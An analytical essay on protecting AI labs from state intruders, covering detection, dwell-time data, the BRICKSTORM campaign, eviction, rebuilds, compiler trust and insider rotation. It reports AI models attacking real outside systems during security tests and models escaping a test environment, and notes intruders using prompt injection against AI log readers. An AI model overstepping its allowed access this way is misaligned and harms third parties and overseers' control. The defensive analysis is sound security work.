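For small changes, raising the removal rate by 1% reduces the share of models exposed 1 + *t*(*a* + *r*) times as much as cutting the entry rate by 1%. With a three-month time to theft, this ratio is about 1.4 for yearlong stays and about 4 for monthlong stays. A lab has to weigh removal's advantage in the model against what a 1% change in each rate costs.

Suppose a lab where intruders stay for a year can spend a million dollars either on cutting its entry rate by 20% or on raising its removal rate by 15%. Cutting entry reduces the share of models exposed from 26% to 22.3%, while raising removal reduces it to 22.7%, so prevention is slightly better. Prevention is much better if the lab cares about the number of separate thefts, because faster removal would leave that at 0.26 a year. A lab that already removes intruders within a month would get more from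 removal, but either option would reduce its exposure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. It might do better to spend the money looking for careful intruders who aren't counted in its average length of stay.

Judging faster removal by small improvements can also understate its value. In the model, shortening intruders' stays from a year to nine months reduces theft only a little, but shortening them to one month nearly eliminates it. A lab should therefore also compare the whole improvement with the prevention it could buy for the same money. It should spend where each dollar most reduces losses from stolen AI models, counting a dangerous model as a larger loss than one that rivals will soon match.

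## Finding an intruder who is trying to stay hidden

Unless a lab rebuilds everything on a schedule, it can only remove the intruders it knows about, so its removal rate depends heavily on how soon it notices them. An intelligence service makes its intrusion hard to notice by using real employees' accounts and doing things those employees might do.

### From records to alarms

Suppose an attacker has an administrator's password and uses it one night to copy a virtual server that stores other passwords. This leaves traces in several places. The login system records who logged in, when and from where. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on laptops and servers, records which programs start and what they open. Network equipment records which machines exchange data and how much. The software that manages virtual servers records the copy.

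A lab needs to send these records, or logs, to a separate store as soon as they appear, because an intruder with administrator powers can delete whatever stays on the machine. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes an annual summary of the breaches it investigates. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) also recommends an alarm for logs that unexpectedly stop arriving, since an attacker may have switched them off.

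The lab then measures normal activity. Over several weeks, software records which machines each account uses, when it uses them, and how much data it reads. This baseline might show that the administrator logs in to 12 servers, always from a company laptop, and has never copied any of them. But if the intruder was already present during those weeks, the baseline may include the intruder's activity as normal.

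Some alarms come from comparing files and internet addresses with lists from earlier attacks, which works badly against a state that uses new tools for each victim. Others come from rules the lab writes in advance, such as a ban on copying the password server, or from departures from the baseline, such as an administrator doing something for the first time. An analyst then checks for an innocent explanation, perhaps by phoning the administrator to ask whether they did it. If they didn't, an intruder was using their account.

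### Hunting, and finding out how far an intruder has spread

Analysts can also search without waiting for an alarm, by guessing what a careful intruder would do and looking for signs of it in the logs. Mandiant recommends ranking activity by how common it is and looking at the rarest cases. If 4,000 servers run the same 60 programs at start-up and two of them also run a 61st, an analyst should look at those two.

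People hunting for an intruder need to know which devices the lab owns. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) advises companies to begin with a list of every device, including door-badge systems, video-conferencing equipment and old machines that should have been retired. A company can compare the addresses active on its network with those of the devices that report to its EDR software. Any address that appears only in the first group belongs to a device that the software isn't monitoring.

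Once analysts find one compromised machine, they list the accounts the intruder used there, the other machines those accounts reached, and the accounts in use on those machines. They repeat this until they find nothing new. They also trace the intrusion back to its point of entry so that the lab can close it. Old backups help because they preserve a machine as it was before the intruder removed the evidence. This work depends on logs that go back far enough. Missing a single machine or supplier can give the intruder a way back in.

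### What dwell times show

In the breaches Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant attributes much of the rise to long-term espionage and to North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. The median has still fallen since 2015, when it was 146 days, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*.

| Who first told the victim | All cases, 2024 | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware cases, 2025 |
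|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or systems | 43% | 52% | 41% |
| An outside organisation | 43% | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | Not comparable | 14% | 44% |

Victims are getting better at finding intruders themselves, and they find them sooner than outsiders do. According to longform.social, the median time to discovery was nine days when the victim found the intruder and 25 days when an outside organisation did.

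These figures are a poor guide to how long a spy could stay hidden in an AI lab. Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid, which ends their dwell time whether or not the victim's detection works. The median was 122 days for both espionage and the North Korean workers, almost nine times the overall figure.

The median stay can be short even when some intruders remain for years. If 85 of 100 intruders are criminals whom their victims discover within two weeks, the median will be under two weeks whether the other 15 stay for one year or ten.

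Even the 122-day figure leaves out the most successful spies, because Mandiant can only count intrusions that someone has discovered. A spy who entered in 2025 and stays hidden until 2028 can't appear in the figures for 2025. If the oldest logs no longer exist, investigators may only be able to establish the minimum time the intruder had been there.

The Hacker News' *Daxin Resurfaces in Taiwan Alongside Stupig Pre-Login SYSTEM Backdoor* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which researchers at Symantec and Carbon Black found two pieces of spying software on a computer at a Taiwanese manufacturer. Both had creation dates from early 2013, and the researchers suspect that the intrusion went unnoticed for 13 years. Those dates don't show when the attacker installed the software, and nobody knows when the attacker got in. But the computer only began sending security data to the researchers in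 May 2026, so the intrusion couldn't have affected anyone's average for how long intrusions go unnoticed before then.

Even a perfect dwell-time figure would be too short to use as an intruder's length of stay, because eviction comes after discovery.

### The BRICKSTORM campaign

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets an attacker return to a machine and control it remotely. In September 2025, Yoder and colleagues described a campaign in which suspected Chinese groups used BRICKSTORM to spy on American organisations. Mandiant had been investigating the campaign since March. The victims included law firms, technology companies, online software providers and firms that run business processes for others. The attackers had stayed hidden for 393 days on average, a figure Mandiant repeats in its 2026 report.

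The intruders took information that would interest anyone spying on an AI lab. They read the emails of important staff, sometimes developers and system administrators, and in several cases used valid passwords to download internal code repositories. Yoder and colleagues also think some victims were useful for reaching their customers or for learning about undiscovered software flaws.

The attackers avoided ordinary monitoring mostly by installing the backdoor on appliances, special-purpose devices such as firewalls and storage systems, which usually can't run EDR software. Companies often leave these devices off their inventories and don't collect logs from them. From there, the attackers used real employees' passwords to move to other machines, so the logins looked legitimate.

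The attackers also got around the monitoring on better-protected servers. In at least two cases they used the virtual-machine manager to copy important servers, then read the copies without switching them on, so the security software on them never ran. In one log that Yoder and colleagues published, the attacker deleted the copy within half an hour. The virtual-machine manager still recorded the copying, so a hunter who checked could have found it. Lists of known malicious files and addresses were much less useful, because investigators never saw the attackers reuse a file or control address with a second victim.

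Many companies keep logs for 90 days. If an intruder stays for 393 days, the record of how they got in is gone about ten months before anyone looks for it. In several cases the attackers had also removed BRICKSTORM from a machine, and investigators learned it had been there only by examining old backups. At one victim, the attackers installed a new copy after the investigation had begun and set it to stay silent until a date months away, so a search for suspicious internet traffic during the investigation would have missed it.

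The campaign had been running for some time and had other victims. SecurityWeek links the backdoor to a 2023 attack on MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government. Nextgov's *China is using advanced ‘Brickstorm’ malware against government and IT orgs* (2025) reports that investigators also found it in the F5 breach.

CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a joint report by American and Canadian security agencies, gives the most useful timeline. At one victim, the attackers used a web server on April 11, 2024, and that day copied a database of accounts from the outer part of the network. The next day they copied the equivalent database from the internal network, which gave them the password of an outside IT provider. They used that password to reach the virtual-machine manager and installed BRICKSTORM there. They still had access on September 3, 2025, almost 17 months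 later. CISA doesn't know when or how they first got into the web server, so they may have been preparing for much longer than two days.

In another case, the security firm Volexity found in September 2025 that attackers had been inside an organisation for at least 18 months. According to The Hacker News (2026), they returned after the first clean-up using stolen administrator passwords. Investigators discovered only then that the attackers had also compromised the organisation's IT provider, which was probably how they first got in. The first investigation had missed this part of the intrusion because it was on another company's equipment.

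### Why most alarms are false

Logs from every appliance would have helped these victims but also given the analysts more to read. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) showed that even a very accurate detector can be almost useless when intrusions are rare.

Suppose one in every million sessions, meaning periods of activity by one account, is malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million sessions it will almost certainly catch the malicious one, but it will also raise about 1,000 false alarms. In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

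*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here that comes to about 0.1%. A lab with a million sessions a day would have 1,000 false alarms a day. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the lab needs about 21 analysts working eight-hour days. A better detection rate hardly helps, since even a perfect one would leave the same number of false alarms.

Axelsson's example is a small network that produces a million log entries a day, of which about 20 come from intrusions. If the detector catches every intrusion but wrongly flags one harmless entry in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. Raising that share to two-thirds requires a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, which he doubted real systems could reach while still catching most intrusions. He also expected that people who see mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms.

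The table applies the same arithmetic to some other ways of raising an alarm, with invented detection rates.

| What triggers an alarm | Malicious sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Two independent signals together | 98% | 1 in 1 million | About 1 |
| Two signals that often have the same innocent cause | 98% | 1 in 10,000 | About 100 |
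| Use of a decoy | 20% | 1 in 10 million | 0.5 |

Combining signals helps most when they have different innocent explanations. Employees who travel often log in from a new country and at an unusual hour, so seeing both signals together is weaker evidence of an intruder than it seems. A login from a new country is much harder to explain innocently if the user then copies a password server.

A decoy is something that no employee has a reason to touch, such as a fake password in a document or a server that does no work. Most malicious sessions won't touch one, but an alarm from a decoy is well worth investigating. The chance of an alarm also grows as the intruder keeps returning. If each session has an independent 20% chance of touching a decoy, the chance of at least one alarm within ten sessions is 89%. However, an intruder who knows where the decoys are can avoid them, and one who does almost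 nothing for a year, as the F5 attackers reportedly did, has few occasions to touch one.

A lab can also restrict what counts as normal activity. Yoder and colleagues point out that an appliance's management address should contact the internet only to fetch updates or send crash reports to its maker, so almost any other connection deserves investigation. VPNCentral's *Chinese APT VerdantBamboo used BRICKSTORM malware to hide on firewalls* says that such a connection exposed the intruder in Volexity's case, when a storage appliance contacted a domain that didn't belong to its maker. That detection came only after at least 18 months. A lab could apply the same rule to its weights by allowing only a handful of named programs to read them and investigating every other attempt.

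*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes responding to doubtful alarms with policies based on waiting times, because acting on all of them is expensive and ignoring them makes detection pointless. Waiting can give analysts more evidence, but it also gives more time to a thief who needs only a few days to finish.

### Why AI labs are harder to watch

Training a large model moves huge amounts of data, which can hide a slow theft. If a lab saves a 10-terabyte copy of its model every hour, 240 terabytes a day move between the training machines and storage. A thief who spends 50 days moving one copy across the same network adds 0.2 terabytes a day, less than a tenth of 1%. Ordinary changes in the training schedule would set off any simple volume alarm sensitive enough to catch this. The theft is easier to see where data leaves the lab, especially if the lab limits how much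 can go out.

Inspecting the contents of all that traffic takes equipment and computing power, and a lab may not want to slow down expensive training machines with security software. The lab can still record who opens the weights and what program they use. This produces far fewer records than inspecting every transfer.

Baselines also work poorly for researchers, who start large jobs at midnight, write new tools, copy files to try something out and read other teams' code. A spy using a researcher's account can do all of this without looking odd. Payroll staff are much more predictable, but they don't have access to the weights. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, add more unusual activity, and labs instruct some of them to attack systems as a test.

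The labs' main advantage is that they can use AI to read the alarms. Suppose a model dismisses 99% of the false alarms in the earlier example and keeps 95% of the true ones. Analysts then check about ten false alarms for each true one, instead of 1,000, and the whole system still catches about 94% of malicious sessions. The model could also read old logs that nobody has had time to look at. But an intruder can sometimes write text that ends up in a log, and might use it to mislead the model. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) says that Mandiant's testers already use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI model reads. And if the model learns what is normal from logs that include the intruder, it may treat the intruder's activity as normal, as any other baseline would.

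### What Anthropic didn't notice

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests, with the earliest cases dating to April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that helped run the tests, and they attacked real systems while looking for the secret information the exercise required them to find.

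Anthropic began checking its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment, and had found all three incidents by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six involved a break-in. The two victims it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic says monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

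These models didn't try to conceal their actions from Anthropic, and the transcripts included their reasoning, in which some of them recognised that the systems might be real. Yet a leading lab had evidence of the break-ins for about three months before it looked in the right place. A spy who deletes logs and imitates employees should be considerably harder to find. But the tests ran on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, so the delay doesn't show how closely the company watches its weights. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, the review took only a day or so, which suggests that regular hunting could find some problems much sooner.

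### Whether a lab can find a thief in time

The evidence from other industries is discouraging. CISA's attackers had two account databases within two days of their first recorded activity and kept their access for almost 17 months. If the average stay is 393 days and stealing the weights takes three months, roughly 79% of intruders would have enough time, according to the earlier time-to-theft formula. Reducing that share to 5% would require an average stay of about a month, counting the intruders whom nobody currently finds. The median stay in espionage cases that victims do discover is already four times as long.

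Labs may be able to do better than the victims in these cases, because weights are much bulkier and easier to confine than passwords and emails. BRICKSTORM's victims left whole classes of device unmonitored, but a well-funded lab can monitor them. If a lab allows only a few ways of reading the weights, investigates every exception within hours and makes copying take weeks, it could plausibly catch even a top-tier state attacker before the copy is complete. This argument rests mostly on engineering, and it fails if the attacker controls one of the approved programs or the system that records the exceptions.

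So a lab probably can't count on finding such an attacker wherever they are in its network before they steal something valuable. It has a reasonable chance of catching them when they go after the weights, but a much smaller one when they go after algorithmic secrets. Late discovery still limits the loss. If CISA's victim had found its attackers after two months and managed to remove them, it could have denied them another 15 months of access.

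## Evicting an intruder and rebuilding from trusted sources

When a lab finds an intruder on one server, switching that server off is often a mistake, because the intruder may have other footholds and will know from losing one that somebody is looking. They can then pause their activity, install backdoors in new places, delete logs or hurry to finish copying what they came for.

A nearly thorough search isn't enough either. If an attacker has five footholds and the lab has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, it will find all five only 59% of the time. With ten footholds, the chance of finding them all falls to 35%.

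### Cutting off every foothold at once

After the SolarWinds hack, CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published an eviction procedure for federal agencies and encouraged other victims to use it. *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (CISA, 2021) says defenders must complete every step, in order.

Responders first establish how far the intruder could have gone by listing every system that accepts the same logins as the compromised server and tracing every password and key stored on that server. If they can't confirm that all use of those credentials was legitimate, CISA tells them to assume the attacker had the most powerful ones.

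Next, the lab has to prepare without the intruder noticing. The BRICKSTORM attackers read administrators' email, so a lab should probably plan its eviction on new laptops with accounts outside the company's login system. An attentive intruder would see some of the preparations CISA suggests, such as closing unneeded routes through the firewall. A lab could describe these as routine maintenance or leave them until the day of the eviction. The lab also needs as many computers as possible switched on that day, because a laptop at an employee's home may miss the changes. CISA suggests confining computers that connect later to a small separate network until the defenders have updated and checked them.

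Waiting lets the defenders learn more about the intrusion, but it also gives the intruder more time. If the intruder is already copying the weights, the lab should cut off access to them immediately, even though this may alert the intruder. If the intruder seems to be reading only old documents, the lab can probably wait another week while it continues the search.

On the chosen day, the defenders disconnect the whole network from the internet. This cuts off remote control through footholds they haven't found, unless they have overlooked a connection. It doesn't stop a recruited employee or a hidden program that can act without instructions. According to SecurityWeek, the disconnection lasts three to five days.

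While the network is offline, the defenders:

- reset the login system's master key twice, because the system still accepts the previous key after a single reset;
- remove the malware they know about, and check the software on network equipment against the manufacturer's records;
- cancel any authentication device, such as a phone that approves logins, that they can't account for;
- rebuild the machines the attacker altered;
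- replace administrators' accounts, passwords and encryption keys, including those for network equipment;
- separate the cloud systems from the office network, and cancel existing login sessions.

CISA puts most password changes after the rebuilding. This order makes sense because an intruder who still controls a machine can capture a new password typed into it.

CISA's guidance says a machine may not need rebuilding if an attacker read its data but left no sign of altering it. This exception looks too generous for an AI lab. The operators of the BRICKSTORM backdoor erased it from some machines, so a lack of visible changes is weak evidence that a machine wasn't altered.

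The defenders then check that they have completed each task on every machine and account, and keep any machine with unfinished tasks off the network. Senior managers decide when to reconnect, based on how much they trust the work. Tightening administrators' accounts takes up to another 60 days, and CISA expects this to disrupt normal business.

Reconnecting also lets an overlooked backdoor contact its owner again. Steve Alder, editor-in-chief of The HIPAA Journal, quotes CISA's warning that the SolarWinds attackers had shown "extreme patience with follow-on activity". A first week without suspicious activity is therefore weak evidence that the intruder is gone.

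CISA's newer approach tailors the plan to the attack. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced two free resources, a planning application called Playbook-NG and a database of defensive actions called COUN7ER. According to the *Eviction Strategies Tool User Guide*, a defender selects the attacker's techniques from a standard catalogue or starts from a template for a known group. The application then lists matching actions. The database describes each action's purpose, the preparation it needs, its risks and how to carry it out.

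Jermaine Roebuck, a CISA official quoted by MeriTalk, said organisations had struggled to identify the right steps and put them in the right order. The tool should help with this, but most of the plan depends on what investigators have found. If they miss a backdoor in a storage appliance, they won't select the technique behind it, and the plan may not include removing it. The tool adds some generally useful actions by default, which could make up for a few of these omissions.

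### Rebuilding without waiting for an alarm

A scheduled rebuild avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on finding anything. The US standards agency NIST already recommends a version of this to organisations that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. myctrl.tools' *System Refresh from Trusted State* reproduces the 2021 requirement to refresh chosen systems from "a known, trusted state" at a frequency the organisation sets. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, Revision 3 (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), replaced the 2021 edition in May 2026.

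The final draft of the revision, NIST's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI* (2025), splits the idea into two requirements. One covers temporary systems, which an organisation starts from a known state and shuts down after each session or at an interval it chooses. The other requires the software and data for a refresh to come from trusted sources, such as offline storage or discs that nobody can rewrite.

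NIST gives the main argument for refreshing systems on a schedule in its discussion of temporary systems. With a schedule, organisations don't have to determine whether an attacker is inside, "which may be difficult or impossible". NIST doesn't specify the number of days between refreshes. They should happen often enough to stop an attack from spreading, but not so often that the system becomes unstable.

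None of these requirements automatically applies to an AI lab. A federal agency can write them into a contract, but Pillitteri and Ross don't expect agencies to choose all of them.

A lab that rebuilds on a schedule without investigating may never learn how an intruder got in, and may reinstall the same weakness. Rebuilding can also destroy evidence, so before wiping anything, the lab should save copies of a sample of machines for analysts to examine.

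### What a rebuild has to replace

Reinstalling an operating system is the familiar part of a rebuild. An intruder can also hide in the layers above and below it.

| Layer | What the lab replaces | How an intruder may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Passwords, encryption keys, login sessions and authentication devices | An old key in a script or email still works |
| Operating systems | Everything on the disk | The supposedly clean copy dates from after the intrusion |
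| Build tools | Compilers (programs that turn code into software), the servers that run them, and code from outside | The tools add a backdoor to software made from clean code |
| Firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device | Firmware on servers, network equipment, storage and AI chips | It survives when the lab wipes the disk, and can falsely report that nothing has changed |
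| Hardware | Parts that show signs of tampering or that nobody can check | The replacement comes from the same compromised supplier |

If an intruder has been inside for as long as those in the BRICKSTORM campaign were, restoring a backup from last month would probably bring the intruder back. A backup from two years ago might be safe, but the lab would have to fix its old security flaws before connecting it to anything.

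NIST advises organisations to verify firmware updates before installing them and to block unauthorised changes. It warns that tampering with firmware can leave malicious code permanently in place. A lab can reload firmware from the manufacturer, ideally using separate equipment, because the device's existing firmware may interfere with the reload. But a large cluster contains many thousands of chips, network cards and power controllers, and a lab may have no independent way to inspect some of them.

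### Thompson's compiler

A lab can read every line of its code and still rebuild its software with a backdoor in it. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, explained how this can happen in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust".

Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password to the login program whenever it compiles that program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see this change, so the attacker adds a second one, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then restore the original source code, which will look clean. Every compiler that the lab builds with the altered one will still contain the backdoor, and so will every login program that those compilers produce.

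A lab that rebuilds from source code also has to trust the tools that build it. The SolarWinds attackers tampered with the company's software while its servers were building it, so a review of the stored code wouldn't have found the backdoor.

Reproducible builds would help against that kind of attack. Developers remove anything that makes the finished file vary, such as the date, so that the same code and tools always produce an identical file. Several people then build the software on separate machines and compare the results. If one machine adds a backdoor, its file won't match the others. But if everyone uses Thompson's altered compiler, the files will match even though they all contain the backdoor.

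Diverse double-compiling, a method developed by David A. Wheeler, tests the compiler itself. The lab first confirms that its compiler can reproduce itself exactly from its source code. It then compiles that source code with an unrelated compiler, which produces a second version that should behave the same way, although the file will be different. Finally, it uses the second version to compile the same source code again. The result should match the original compiler exactly. If it doesn't, the original may contain something that didn't come from the source code.

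This test can fail if both compilers contain the same backdoor, or if the machine running it is compromised. It can't reveal a backdoor that is in the source code itself, and a lab can't run it on software it receives without source code, such as some of the tools that AI chip makers supply. Still, an attacker would have to compromise several unrelated tools in compatible ways, which is much harder than altering one.

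### What the lab has to bring with it

A lab that replaces every machine still has to keep its research, and anything it moves to the new systems may let the intruder back in.

Code is the most obvious risk. A lab could start from a copy made before the intrusion and review every later change, but that might mean checking more than a year of work by hundreds of people. AI may have written some of that code, leaving no human author to ask about it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that lab insiders said AI had written as much as half of their lab's code by February 2025. A lab will probably have to focus its review on the code that handles logins, builds software or accesses the weights, and give the rest fewer permissions on the new systems.

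Training data is mostly text and images, which don't run by themselves, but the scripts that process it do run, and some file formats can contain instructions. The data can also be harmful without containing malware. An attacker who adds carefully chosen examples may be able to make the model misbehave when it sees a particular phrase, and reinstalling the operating system doesn't fix that.

An intruder can plant malicious code in checkpoints, the copies of a model that a lab saves during training, or alter the numbers they store. Some older checkpoint formats can run code when a program opens them, so a lab should convert such files on an isolated machine to a format that stores only numbers. Conversion preserves any changes the attacker made to the numbers. The lab can detect changes made after a checkpoint was saved by comparing it with a digital fingerprint recorded offline, but this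 won't reveal tampering during training. The lab may then have to choose between using a checkpoint it doubts and repeating months of expensive training.

Staff also move to the rebuilt systems, bringing phones, personal notes and reused passwords, and an employee recruited by the intruder gets a new account like everyone else. Supporters of eviction therefore want to rotate people as well.

### Midnight Blizzard and Salt Typhoon

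Attackers can use material they obtained earlier even after losing their original access, as Microsoft found in 2024. In November 2023, Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian intelligence group that the US government blames for SolarWinds, guessed the password of an old test account. It used that account's permissions to read the email of some senior managers and of security and legal staff. Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, and disclosed it a week later.

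In March the company reported that the group was using information from the stolen emails to break into other systems, or to try to. The group had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the emails contained secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft, and the company was warning those customers. Password-guessing attempts were up to ten times as frequent in February as in January. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the group had compromised the systems Microsoft runs for customers.

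From what Microsoft has published, it's unclear whether the group kept hidden access throughout or got back in from outside. Either way, changing only the passwords of accounts the group had used would have left it with other passwords to try. A lab has to search its email, chats and documents for passwords and keys, replace every one it finds, and ask its partners to replace any they sent.

Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, broke into several large American telecoms companies and collected call records and some private communications. In December 2024 a CISA official, Jeff Greene, said the agency couldn't be certain that the companies had removed the group. Later that month AT&T and Verizon said they had secured their networks. In July 2025 Brett Leatherman, who led the FBI's cyber division, called the group "largely contained".

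Containment falls short of eviction, because contained intruders can't easily spread or send data out but may still have a way in. Telecoms companies are also a hard case, because they run huge networks full of old equipment and can't disconnect them for five days. An AI lab can stop its training cluster without interrupting anyone's phone service. But some of the richest companies in America needed months to contain a Chinese state operation, so a lab shouldn't plan on removing one in a few days.

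### What rebuilding would cost

AI labs don't publish the daily cost of their clusters, but a rough estimate is possible. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* mentions a data centre worth $2 billion. If the data centre loses its value evenly over four years, each idle day wastes about $1.4 million, not counting electricity or staff.

CISA's three to five days apply to disconnecting an office network, and a cluster could in principle keep training during that time. The table assumes the whole cluster stops. It also includes a two-week case for a lab that also reloads firmware and checks its hardware.

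| Idle time for each rebuild | Yearly rebuilds | Quarterly rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| Three days | $4 million (0.8% of the year) | $16 million (3.3%) |
| Five days | $7 million (1.4%) | $27 million (5.5%) |
| Two weeks | $19 million (3.8%) | $77 million (15%) |

A lab with a $20 billion cluster would lose ten times as much money but the same share of the year. Lost staff time could cost as much as the idle machines. If 1,000 people who each cost $2,000 a day couldn't work for five days, each rebuild would cost the lab another $10 million.

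The lab may worry more about delay than about either. Quarterly rebuilds of five days each would take 20 days a year, about a tenth of the six-and-a-half-month lead that American models have over Chinese ones, according to 80,000 Hours.

In the earlier rebuild example, moving from yearly to quarterly rebuilds cut the share of time an intruder was inside from 21% to 6%. If each rebuild takes five days, the extra rebuilds cost about $21 million in idle machines. If the lab finishes one model a year and any intruder inside at that moment would steal it, the extra rebuilds are worth the money if a theft would cost the lab more than about $135 million, which is less than the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra.

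This assumes that each rebuild removes every intruder. If each rebuild instead has an independent 50% chance of doing so, an intruder is inside 44% of the time with yearly rebuilds and 16% with quarterly ones. So frequent imperfect rebuilds could work better than an annual perfect one. But the failures may not be independent. An attacker hiding in firmware that the lab never reloads will survive every rebuild, and the lab would then do better to rebuild less often but more thoroughly.

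Rolling rebuilds reduce the idle time. A lab could rebuild 5% of its machines each week and finish in 20 weeks, while the other 95% keep running. If each machine is out of service for a day, a full round costs the equivalent of one idle day for the whole cluster, or $1.4 million. However, an intruder on an old machine can spread to any new one that accepts its commands, and can keep reinfecting rebuilt machines indefinitely. To prevent this, the lab would first have to replace the systems that control logins and software installation, and then stop new machines from accepting commands from old ones.

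Rebuilding between training runs makes it easier to cut intruders off completely, because the lab can stop everything at once. It also removes them just before the new weights exist. The break between runs may be shorter than it sounds, since labs also use their clusters for experiments and for serving customers.

For most labs, the sensible compromise is probably to rebuild the login systems, build servers and weight storage completely before each major training run, and to replace ordinary machines on a rolling schedule. The critical systems are a small part of the cluster, so the lab can check their firmware and build tools much more carefully. It could also prepare the replacements in advance and switch over within hours.

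### Starting again in a new data centre

Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, think existing facilities are too compromised for repairs of this kind. In an April 2025 report based on more than 100 interviews, they conclude that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. They also conclude that a US government project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would need a new data centre with security designed in from the start. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that the country could end up with dozens of sites that nobody can make secure enough.

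This conclusion is stronger than the public evidence for it. Lab insiders told Harris and Harris that states were regularly stealing model weights, but no public case confirms this, and the published report leaves out sensitive details. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims about its security appeared outdated. The argument about upgrading is easier to assess. Reinstalling software will not remove a weakness in the building, the power equipment or the chips.

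The obvious objection is that construction is slow. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, notes that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while AI models advance within months. He sees this as a reason to start immediately, as do Harris and Harris, who wanted the US to be ready to break ground on a secure gigawatt-scale site within months. But if construction takes three years and a lab finishes a new model every six months, then even with an immediate start the lab will train six models at its old sites, without the new site's protection.

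A new site also doesn't guarantee trusted hardware. Harris and Harris point out that American data centres depend on Chinese manufacturers for important components, and that moving production to the United States would take years too. A lab that builds quickly may have to use these Chinese components, and waiting for safer ones would keep it in its old buildings longer.

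## Rotating people and their access

A lab can rebuild every machine or move into a new data centre and still employ someone whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited, because that person's access doesn't depend on malware or a stolen password.

Rotating insiders between jobs could end a spy's access even if nobody suspects them. The spy's successor may notice something odd at the handover, such as a script that copies files to an unfamiliar server. An intelligence service also has less reason to spend a year befriending an employee who will soon change jobs.

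Rotating people doesn't work unless the lab also removes their old permissions. In a story that NDTV republished, Reuters reports that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because the company stored most of its code in one repository. An engineer who changed teams but could still read that repository would have lost very little access. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights.

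### How many spies to expect

For *AI 2027*, Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the people with access to a leading US lab's most valuable recent findings are leaking them to China, either as spies or under coercion. He bases this roughly on the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's 1,000 most important employees, which implies about five spies. In his forecast, the share peaks at 1% in 2026, when around 2,000 people have access, so about 20 would be leaking. The lab then cuts the group to 200 people during 2027 and to about 100 by the end of the year.

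One historical project is a weak basis for the estimate. The estimate counts only spies who later became known, and some of them volunteered out of sympathy for the Soviet Union, which may not have a close equivalent today. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, is 90% certain that spies have already infiltrated the big labs, according to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*. This is only his opinion, but it's compatible with a much lower rate than Dean's, because a 90% chance of at least one spy among 2,000 people requires only about 0.12% of them to be spies.

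Suppose 100 people have access and each independently has Dean's 0.5% chance of being a spy. The chance that the group includes at least one spy is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%. If the lab replaces all 100 every year, 500 people will have held the posts after five years, and the chance that a spy had access at some time is 1 − 0.995^500, or 92%. The expected number of spies at any moment is still 0.5, because each newcomer is as likely to be a spy as the person they replaced.

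A lab that worries about a single dangerous theft is therefore worse off with rotation. It should expect 2.5 spies over the five years instead of 0.5. Each spy has access for one year rather than five, but a year is plenty of time to copy something.

### When rotation still helps

That calculation assumes that spies were recruited before they took the post. The table instead assumes that everyone is honest on their first day and that a foreign intelligence service recruits 0.2% of the people in these posts each year. It compares keeping the same 100 people for five years with replacing them yearly. The last two rows also assume that recruiting someone takes nine months.

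| When people become spies | Staffing | Chance of at least one spy in five years | Average number of spies in post | Average time each has access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before taking the post | Same people | 39% | 0.5 | Five years |
| Before taking the post | Replaced yearly | 92% | 0.5 | One year |
| At any time in the post | Same people | 63% | 0.5 | Two and a half years |
| At any time in the post | Replaced yearly | 63% | 0.1 | Six months |
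| After at least nine months in the post | Same people | 57% | 0.4 | About two years |
| After at least nine months in the post | Replaced yearly | 22% | Under 0.01 | Six weeks |

Rotation looks excellent in the last row only because the service has to start over with each new person. If it can work out who will get the post next, it can befriend that person in advance. A lab would have to keep its rotation plans fairly quiet, which is hard when colleagues need to know who is taking over.

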